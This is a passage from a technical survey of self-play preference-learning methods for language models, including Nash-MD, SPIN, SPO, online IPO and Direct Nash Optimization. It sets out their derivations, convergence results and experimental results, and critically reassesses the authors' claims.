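Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. They trained preference and reward models with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 comparisons. The policy was a 770-million-parameter model from the same family. It first went through supervised fine-tuning, and each method then trained it for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline used policy gradients with the reward model and a penalty weight of 0.05, while the game-based methods used a weight of 0.008. The team chose both weights after trying several. The two aren't comparable because the RLHF weight applies to scores and the other to probabilities.

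PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of methods. The table gives the share that Nash-MD-PG won for each $\beta$. The last column uses the preference model from training and includes the KL terms, so it shows how well each policy did on the game's objective.

| β | Against the fine-tuned starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Against RLHF, by the training objective |
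|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 16.7% |

The best setting, $\beta = 0.125$, won 59.8% of the time against RLHF and 59.2% against pure self-play. Pure self-play won 48.9% against RLHF, a tie given the margin of error of about 2.3 points. None of the four Nash-EMA variants clearly beat RLHF, with win rates between 32% and 51%.

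Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and report that Nash-MD-PG with $\beta$ at 0.125, 0.25 or 0.375 outperforms all the other models, including RLHF. The results support a more cautious reading. The win rate against RLHF is 59.8% at $\beta = 0.125$, 51.9% at 0.25 and 56.1% at 0.375. No obvious mechanism would make it fall and then rise like this, and the changes are too large to come from the sampling of pairs. Differences between training runs, which the margin of error does not include, probably account for some of the variation. Picking the best of several settings from the same table that reports its score also biases that score upward. Self-play beat RLHF by 74% to 26% on the objective it trained on but had no lead when PaLM 2 was the judge, so much of its gain did not carry over to another judge.

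The policy that trained against the fixed starting model did worst, and its training seems to have stopped making progress. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to exploit the preference model, but then it should have scored very well on the training objective against the starting model. It scored 93.3% there, the lowest of all the methods, while $\beta = 0.125$ reached 98.6%. Once a policy beats a fixed opponent nearly every time, the payoff hardly distinguishes a good summary from a better one. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps the comparison informative, which is a reason to use self-play even if human preferences contain no cycles.

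A few months later Calandriello and colleagues, several of whom had worked on NLHF, ran a more careful comparison on summarization with policies of the same size. They tuned each method, ran it with three random seeds and again used PaLM 2 as judge. Nash-MD-PG now beat the RLHF baseline 72.9% of the time. The comparison put the baseline at a disadvantage, though, because it trained for only 10,000 steps, while the other methods trained for up to 30,000 and were each represented by the checkpoint that did best against it. An online version of DPO, which does not aim for the equilibrium, beat the baseline 72.7% of the time and was statistically indistinguishable from Nash-MD-PG.

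The mixture also lost its advantage. Online IPO, which is equivalent on average to pure self-play but updates both responses in each pair, beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time. When Calandriello and colleagues added the mixture to online IPO, the new version won 48.5% of its comparisons with the original, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

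## January 2024: Training a model to tell demonstrations from its own outputs (SPIN)

Nash learning from human feedback still needs a judge trained on comparisons. In January 2024, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles proposed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs neither a judge nor comparisons. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and reuse the demonstrations from that stage. The model writes its own answer to each prompt and is trained to tell the demonstration from its answer. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

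The SPIN researchers saw room for improvement because the supervised model still wrote worse answers than the ones it had trained on. Asked how most commuters in Southampton travel, it gave exact figures that it had probably made up, including 55% driving and 23% taking public transport. The demonstration answer first said it had no current data, then named buses as historically the most popular choice.

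### Two players, one network

Write $\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ for the distribution that the demonstrations come from and $\pi_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. Each round has two players. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that should give high scores to demonstrations and low scores to samples from $\pi_t$. The plainest goal would be to make the average gap $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$ as large as possible, where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ a sample. But that gap has no upper limit, because $f$ can push the scores of the samples toward minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore pass the gap through the logistic loss and minimize

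$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}},\,y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\Big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when the two scores are equal. It falls toward zero as the gap grows, so widening an already large gap barely reduces the loss.

The opponent is a language model that tries to write responses the main player will score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$:

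$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\eta$. Its solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$.

So far this resembles a generative adversarial network, a 2014 design in which one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real data. SPIN needs only one network, thanks to a restriction on $f$. Suppose $f$ must have the form

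$$f(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

for some setting $\theta$ of the language model's parameters. Putting this into the opponent's solution gives $\pi_t \cdot \pi_\theta/\pi_t = \pi_\theta$. In other words, the opponent's best reply to a main player built from $\pi_\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so training the main player also produces the next opponent. The two steps collapse into a single loss:

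$$L(\theta,\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Since $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, this is exactly the DPO loss. The demonstration is always the preferred response, the model's own sample is the rejected one, and the reference policy is the model from the previous round. Anyone with working DPO code can run SPIN by changing the data and updating the reference policy each round.

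The two methods reach this formula from different assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the Bradley-Terry model of how judges choose. SPIN has no judge and uses the logistic function only as a convenient way to keep the main player's scores from growing too large. Chen and colleagues show that other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$, would also work, but the formula would then no longer match DPO's.

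### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 assumes that $\ell$ is convex and never increasing, that its slope at zero is negative, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. It then has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if $\pi_t = \pi_{\text{data}}$, then $\theta_t$ is a global minimum of $L(\theta,\theta_t)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Necessity: if $\pi_t \ne \pi_{\text{data}}$, there exists an appropriately chosen $\lambda$ such that $\theta_t$ is not a global minimum.

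The proof of sufficiency uses symmetry. When the demonstration and the sample come from the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so each gap $z$ is as likely as $-z$. By convexity, $\tfrac12[\ell(z) + \ell(-z)]$ is at least $\ell(0)$, so the expected loss is too, and leaving the model unchanged already achieves $\ell(0)$.

For necessity, let $g(\lambda)$ be the loss of a model that jumps straight to $\pi_{\text{data}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ it equals $\ell(0)$, the loss of staying put. Its slope there is

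$$g'(0) = \ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{data}})\big],$$

which is negative whenever the two distributions differ. For small enough $\lambda$, then, jumping to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is better than staying, and $\theta_t$ can't be a minimum.

The second half guarantees only that some small $\lambda$ works, so the value in use may be too large. A slightly stronger assumption fixes this, namely that the model can also represent the geometric mixtures $\pi_t^{1-s}\pi_{\text{data}}^{s}$ that lie between the two policies. The loss of such a mixture is $g(\lambda s)$, so for any positive $\lambda$ a short enough step toward the data lowers the loss.

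Even the stronger version shows only that training stays at $\pi_{\text{data}}$ if it gets there and can't settle anywhere else. It doesn't show whether the rounds get closer to $\pi_{\text{data}}$, which depends heavily on $\lambda$.

### How far each round moves

For the logistic loss one can work out exactly where a round would end if it found the global minimum. Take any two responses $y$ and $y'$. The pair turns up with $y$ as the demonstration with probability $a = \pi_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_t(y')$, and the other way round with probability $b = \pi_{\text{data}}(y')\,\pi_t(y)$. If $z$ is the gap $f(y) - f(y')$, the two cases together contribute $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$, which is smallest at $z = \log(a/b)$. The best main player therefore scores each response by $\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$, up to a constant. Setting this equal to $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ gives Chen and colleagues'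 Theorem 5.4:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Responses that the model underproduces become more likely and those it overproduces become less likely. Dividing both sides by $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and taking logarithms shows by how much:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_{\text{data}}} = \Big(1-\frac1\lambda\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{data}}} + c_t(x).$$

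The constant $c_t(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every response. So each round multiplies the model's error, measured as a log ratio, by $1 - 1/\lambda$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > ½$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The demonstrations use them 80% and 20% of the time, and the model starts at 50% each. With $\lambda = 2$, each update takes the geometric mean of the model's and the demonstrations' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots of 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2 are 0.632 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.667 and 0.333. The next two rounds raise the first response's probability to 0.739 and then 0.771. The table gives this probability for other values of $\lambda$.

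| λ | Factor 1 − 1/λ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.910 | 0.684 | 0.858 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | below 10⁻⁴⁸ | nearly 1 |

At $\lambda = 1$, a single round makes the model match the data distribution exactly. Between ½ and 1, the model overshoots in alternating directions, by less each round. At ½ it alternates between the same two policies forever, and below ½ the swings grow. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat SPIN as a form of imitation learning and prove that for $\lambda \ge 1$, each exact round reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t)$ to at most $1 - 1/\lambda$ times its previous value.

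Chen and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ (called $\beta$ in their appendix, as in DPO code) in the first three rounds and raised it to 5 in the fourth. Nearly all of SPIN's reported gains therefore came with $\lambda = 0.1$, which is in the bottom row of the table, where the exact method would make increasingly wide swings between extremes.

This did not happen, because real training stays far from the exact minimum. Each round made two passes over the data at a low learning rate, with one demonstration per prompt. The logistic loss also flattens quickly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a gap of 50 between the two log ratios brings the loss down to 0.007. Two responses of 250 tokens each reach that gap if every token of the demonstration becomes about 10% more likely and every token of the sample about 10% less likely. After that, the pair has almost no effect on the model. The learning rate,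 the number of passes and this flattening presumably limit each step the most, and the theorem covers none of them. Later variants, including *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), change the loss to make training more stable.

### The experiments

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from those dialogues, using only the opening turn of each, and had the model answer them. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. Half of the losing answers in those rounds therefore came from an older opponent, which departs from the algorithm in the theorems.

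They scored the models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The last two columns are for models that also trained on preference data.

| Test | Starting model | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | SPIN, round 3 | SPIN, round 4 | Starting model + DPO | SPIN, round 4 + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 63.65 | 66.47 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 55.19 | 60.07 |
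| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 72.61 | 78.06 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 33.43 | 37.98 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 84.44 | 86.17 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 58.52 | 59.68 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 61.31 | 64.05 |

The average score rose from 58.14 to 63.16. More than three quarters of that gain comes from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which each rose by 11 or 12 points. MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, fell by about a point and Winogrande by half a point. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives the model no new facts. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

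The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. It may have, but they also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the final one. With $\lambda = 5$ the loss is as flat at a gap of 1 as it was at a gap of 50 before, so the fourth round could be expected to change the model little whether or not it had converged. The theory does not support their reading any better, since it predicts steadily shrinking gains only for values of $\lambda$ that they used only in the final round.

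More supervised training on the same data did not produce these gains. One extra epoch (a full pass over the 200,000 dialogues) lowered the starting model's average from 58.14 to 57.23. In a separate run that fine-tuned Mistral-7B for three epochs, the second and third added less than a point. Results from SPIN's first round, however, kept improving as Chen and colleagues raised the number of pairs from 14,000 to 26,000 to 50,000. This comparison is the strongest result in the paper, because SPIN used demonstrations the model had already seen and added only the model's own answers.

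They also tested whether one long round could replace several short ones. Most of the first round's improvement came in its first two epochs, and further epochs added little and never reached the level of the second round. This shows that fresh samples help more than repeated passes over old ones. It doesn't quite show that the opponent has to improve, as it does in self-play, because the second round also had twice as many pairs. A second batch of answers from the original model might have produced some of the same improvement.

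### The comparison with DPO

The DPO model in the table started from the same supervised checkpoint and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates the answers of several models. SPIN scored half a point below it after the first round and 0.8 points above it after the second. Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN can match or outperform preference training without any preference data.

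That is a fair summary of the leaderboard tests, but the DPO model's preference training was never aimed at them. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) developed its recipe in *Zephyr* to make a model follow users' intentions. They used the leaderboard mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged reasoning and truthfulness, and they warned that it does not directly measure how well a model converses. On MT-Bench, which comes closer to measuring conversation, their DPO-trained model scored 7.34, well above SPIN's 6.78. The scores come from separate evaluations, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is larger than anything SPIN gained after its first round. It is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' statement that the two models are comparable on MT-Bench.

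After the fourth round of SPIN, two epochs of DPO on preference data raised the average score to 64.05, with gains of about 5 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on Winogrande. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using SPIN as an extra stage between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which is a more modest and more convincing proposal than using it to replace preference training.

SPIN needs fewer labels but more computing. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, each round took about an hour and a half to generate answers and between four and nine hours to train. All four rounds took roughly 290 GPU-hours in total, while Tunstall and colleagues' training runs typically took between 32 and 64.

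Reproducing the scores exactly takes some care. In the notes to their released code, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) report that Hugging Face updated the starting checkpoint after their experiments, and that different versions of the evaluation software give different scores, although they expect the trend to hold. They also replaced the datasets they first uploaded, which were wrong. The paper gives a single score for each model with no error bars, which makes a gain of 0.19 points much harder to trust than a gain of five.

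### Who wrote the demonstrations

ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues call them "human-annotated" and describe the main player as learning to separate human responses from generated ones. Their description of the data does mention that OpenAI's Turbo APIs produced the dialogues. The demonstrations come from UltraChat, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and the other the assistant. Tunstall and colleagues identify the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and cut the 1.47 million dialogues to the 200,000 that Chen and colleagues sampled from.

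SPIN's mathematics is the same whoever wrote the demonstrations, but the interpretation changes. The abstract presents SPIN as promising human-level performance "without the need for expert opponents", but in the experiments the 7-billion-parameter model moved toward the output of a stronger model. This is distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a larger one's output. It also makes the comparison with DPO less lopsided than it looks, since SPIN learned from GPT-3.5's answers and DPO from GPT-4's ratings.

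One sample prompt asked how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The starting model referred to "given material" that did not exist. The demonstration explained that the assistant had no access to the latest data and suggested looking at official statistics. After the first round, the model opened with nearly the same disclaimer, then added a paragraph of claims about the local economy. After the third round, it still opened with the disclaimer, then attributed growth forecasts of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the region to a PwC report. The model had learned to give the disclaimer faster than it learned to avoid unsupported claims. One example can't establish a pattern, but it illustrates how a method that rewards resemblance to the demonstrations can succeed by matching only their style.

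### The ceiling

At best, SPIN produces a model that matches $\pi_{\text{data}}$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* likewise describes the outcome as a demonstration-level policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits performance, and they suggest a target that changes over time as a way past the limit. In practice, the model stayed well below it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 7.94 on MT-Bench in Tunstall and colleagues' table, so SPIN closed a little over 40% of the gap between the starting model and the kind of model that wrote its demonstrations.

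A model that matches the data also matches its faults. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers, as a perfect imitator of people would. Similarly, a coding assistant that imitates its training data makes common programming mistakes as often as they appear in that data, when users would prefer the rare, excellent code.

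Plain supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal endpoint. Its loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(\pi_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_{\text{data}})$ measures how varied the demonstrations are and doesn't depend on the model, so the minimum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{data}}$. The remaining term is the KL divergence that exact SPIN reduces by a constant factor per round when $\lambda \ge 1$. Supervised training minimizes this term directly. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, a single run of supervised training would reach $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and SPIN could not improve the model further.

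SPIN's advantage in the experiments must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal. One likely source is its use of the model's own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the disclaimer in the Southampton demonstration, but it lowers the probability of the invented percentages only indirectly, because they never appear in its training data. SPIN samples those percentages and lowers their probability directly. When demonstrations are limited, these samples provide extra information about where the model goes wrong.

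The small $\lambda$ may be another source. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the exact target of the first round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}^{10}/\pi_t^{9}$ rather than equal to $\pi_{\text{data}}$, so it strongly favours responses that are much more typical of the demonstrations than of the model. Training stops long before it reaches this target, but moving towards it could carry the model past the data in some respects. If so, the ceiling applies strictly only to the resting point, and a model that stops after a few rounds could be better than its demonstrations in places, or worse. Chen and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

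SPIN can't deliberately improve on the demonstrations, because it always labels the demonstration as better than the model's answer. Li and colleagues point out that this label is already ambiguous or wrong for a good share of prompts, on which the model's answer is about as good as the demonstration or partly better. The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Once the model matches the data exactly, any judge would prefer the model's answer as often as the demonstration, so the labels carry no information about quality. A judge could still pick the better answer from each pair, and a model trained on those choices could keep improving.

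## January to April 2024: One model playing both sides

Between January and April 2024, three groups put a judge back into self-play and had a single model play both sides of the preference game. Earlier methods had usually needed two learners to find the equilibrium. Dudík and colleagues ran two bandit algorithms against each other, and in 2023 Wang, Liu and Jin reduced the problem to reinforcement learning with several agents. Training two language models takes twice the memory of training one, and networks trained against each other are often unstable. Nash-MD already kept only one policy, but its proof covers one algorithm for the regularized game. In January 2024, Swamy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research proved more generally that any no-regret algorithm can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. They called their method Self-Play Preference Optimization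 (SPO).

### Copeland winners and minimax winners

Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimax winner and contrast it with the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In their example, *a* always beats *c*, *c* always beats *d*, and *d* always beats *a*. A fourth option, *b*, loses to both *a* and *d* but not to *c*. So *a* and *d* tie with two wins each, and choosing between them requires the arbitrary tie-break that Swamy and colleagues object to in reward models. If *a* is chosen, every judge would have preferred *d*.

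The minimax winner is a mixture of *a*, *c* and *d*, each with probability one third. Against this mixture, *a*, *c* and *d* each win half the time, and *b* wins at most a third of the time.

No population of consistent judges could produce this example, because every judge's own preferences would have to form a cycle. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps from *a* to *c* to *d* and back to *a*, so the majorities in such a population average at most two thirds. The argument still holds with these smaller majorities, but the equilibrium then has a smaller advantage over always giving the same answer.

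In a second example with three options, *a* beats *b* 70% of the time, *b* always beats *c*, and *c* always beats *a*. The minimax winner gives *a* and *b* a probability of 5/12 each and *c* 1/6. Swamy and colleagues use the example to prove that RLHF and DPO can miss the minimax winner even with a KL penalty. Their proof gives *a* and *c* equal reward scores, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give *b* a score of about 0.42, *c* 0 and *a* −0.42. The conclusion still holds with these scores, because RLHF starting from equal probabilities makes *a* the least likely of the three, while the minimax winner makes it as likely as *b*.

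### Why one learner is enough

The proof starts with two players who use the same no-regret algorithm and the same initial policy. In the first round each faces an exact copy of itself. The game is symmetric, so any given response earns the same payoff for either player, and both make the same update. They therefore enter the second round with identical policies, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, both players use the same ones.) The second player never does anything the first does not, so one can delete it and score each response against the learner's own current policy:

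$$r_t(x,y) = P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x).$$

Freund and Schapire's argument for two no-regret players then applies unchanged, and the average of the learner's policies approaches the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues state the guarantee as $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, where $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is the total regret after $T$ rounds, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. This bounds the sum of what the two players could gain by switching strategies. Both have the same average policy $\bar\pi$, so each could gain at most half of it. In terms of win probability,

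$$\max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{2T}.$$

If the regret per round has fallen to 0.1, for example, no opponent beats the average policy more than 55% of the time.

The theorem lets developers treat the game as ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that changes as the policy changes. For each prompt, the developer samples two or more answers from the current model, rewards each with the share of the others it beats, and passes these rewards to a standard algorithm such as PPO. Swamy and colleagues point out that this also narrows the difference between SPO and older methods, since the average policy may also approach the minimax winner if a developer repeats DPO, or refits the reward model on fresh comparisons, often enough.

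They also address the worry that a game is an inefficient way to find the best answer when one exists. If some option beats every other by a margin of at least $\Delta$, the error of multiplicative weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the faster bound is useless for a game over all possible texts, because it grows linearly with the number of options, while the usual bound grows only with the square root of its logarithm.

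### Experiments with simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. The baseline kept updating its reward model on new comparisons during training, so it was much closer to SPO than the usual procedure of training a reward model once. A program computed the preferences, so the experiments did not test how either method handles errors in a learned judge.

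They first tested cyclic preferences among three options. As in Munos and colleagues' example, three groups each cared about only one pair of options, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million steps, came very close to the minimax winner, while the policy trained with the reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. Updating the reward model more often should in theory have helped that policy, but it made training unstable.

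In such a population, the equilibrium does not give each group a share of what it wants. If half the people care only that the second option beats the third, the equilibrium picks the first option half the time.

The second cyclic task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and runs that ended further from the centre, up to a distance of 10, did better. The equilibrium policy spreads its end points evenly around a circle. Over the course of training, the robot's end points traced full circles with a radius of about 10, but its direction kept shifting. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average policy over training. The robot seems to have favoured one direction at a time, so stopping training at any point would probably have given a policy that is easy to beat.

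On ordinary control tasks, where the run with the higher total reward always won the comparison, SPO matched or beat the reward-model baseline. SPO used about 1 million comparisons and the baseline 2.5 million, though neither number was tuned. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the preferences, SPO kept up with the baseline in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, but this form of SPO does not. This matters for language models because the judges that compare their outputs are noisy. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

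In the last task, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the run below a limit. SPO learned to do this consistently, while the baseline often struggled. The baseline's reward model scored each time step separately, so it could not represent a rule that treats the end of a run differently. A single score for the whole run could have represented the rule. Reward models for language already score whole responses, so the comparison is less relevant to text than it looks.

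### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached self-play on language models from a different direction in March 2024. They started from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had introduced in 2023 as an alternative to DPO for fixed datasets. For a winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the IPO loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

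DPO keeps pushing the two log ratios apart, with decreasing force, whereas IPO pulls the gap between them toward a fixed size that depends on the penalty weight $\tau$.

To see what this optimizes, take two responses $y$ and $y'$, and let $p$ be the probability that $y$ wins. The target for the gap between $y$ and $y'$ is $1/(2\tau)$ in a share $p$ of comparisons and $-1/(2\tau)$ in the rest, so on average it is $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. Each response has only one log ratio, and that ratio has to fit its comparisons with all the others at once. If a policy $\mu$ wrote both responses, the least-squares fit is the average over opponents drawn from $\mu$, which gives

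$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\mu\mid x)/\tau}.$$

This is the best reply to $\mu$ in the regularized game of Munos and colleagues. Calandriello and colleagues instead drew both responses from the current policy $\pi$ and had a preference model compare them. Training can then settle only where $\pi$ is the best reply to itself, which is the condition for the regularized equilibrium. This result, their Proposition 4.1, does not prove that training reaches that point.

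By Proposition 4.2, the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play update, which is Nash-MD-PG without its mixture. The proof works by expanding the square, using the symmetry between the two samples, and dropping terms that average to zero. Online IPO's steps can be less noisy because each one adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

Online DPO generally settles at a different point from the regularized equilibrium. Suppose there are two responses, the first preferred with probability $p$, and the reference policy is uniform. The log ratio of their probabilities is $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$ at the regularized equilibrium and $\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under online DPO. For $p = 0.9$, these are $0.4/\tau$ and about $2.2/\tau$. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the two agree only when $p = \tfrac12$. Changing the penalty weight would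 remove the difference with two responses, but generally not with more. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

IPO-MD changes online IPO by sampling both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. With the same mixture weight, IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point, but their updates differ because IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture and Nash-MD-PG averages over responses from the current policy.

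Calandriello and colleagues tested both versions on summarization. The preference model was trained on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, but the policies were trained and evaluated on news articles from the XSum dataset. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO won 79.1% of its comparisons with the reinforcement-learning baseline, which trained for less time, and IPO-MD won 77.8%. Online IPO won 60.8% of its comparisons with online DPO and the same share against an online version of SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. Against the same two methods, IPO-MD won 60.0% and 59.4%.

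Calandriello and colleagues conclude that their two methods are closer to a Nash optimum than the others. Beating a few rivals is weak evidence for this, since an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every policy, and PaLM 2 was not the judge used in training. Online DPO tied with Nash-MD-PG, although only Nash-MD-PG shares online IPO's target, up to a small correction for the mixture. How a method uses its samples apparently mattered at least as much as whether it aims for the equilibrium.

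### Direct Nash Optimization

In April 2024, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed playing SPO's game in a few large rounds, in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO). They wanted a method about as simple to run as DPO. SPO and Nash-MD update the policy continually, so the reward keeps changing and training is hard to tune. DNO samples a large batch of responses from the current model, labels them, trains on them for a while, and then samples again.

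The ideal result of each round is the multiplicative weights step, which they call soft policy iteration:

$$\pi^*_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(x,y)},\qquad r_t(x,y) = P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x).$$

Taking logarithms, as in the derivation of DPO, shows that a policy $\pi$ equals this target when $h_\pi(y) = \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$ matches $r_t(x,y)$ up to a constant. The constant cancels when one compares two responses. DNO therefore trains the policy to match differences in reward, using a cross-entropy loss:

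$$-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z),\quad z = \sigma\big(r_t(y_1)-r_t(y_2)\big),\quad \hat z = \sigma\big(h_\pi(y_1)-h_\pi(y_2)\big).$$

The loss for a pair is lowest when $\hat z = z$. If this holds for all pairs, the policy is exactly $\pi^*_{t+1}$. This result does not depend on where the responses come from, so a stronger model can supply some of them.

Squared error would serve the same purpose. *REBEL* (2024), which a group including Swamy published the same month, reduces reinforcement learning to a series of least-squares problems. In each round, the policy learns to make the difference between two responses' log ratios match the difference between their rewards. If the reward is the win rate against the current policy, an exact fit gives the same step as DNO, and Swamy and colleagues list this approach as one way to approximate SPO. In experiments on language modelling and image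 generation, REBEL matched and sometimes outperformed more complex algorithms, but it used reward models and left preference models for later work. SPPO, published in May 2024, also uses a squared error.

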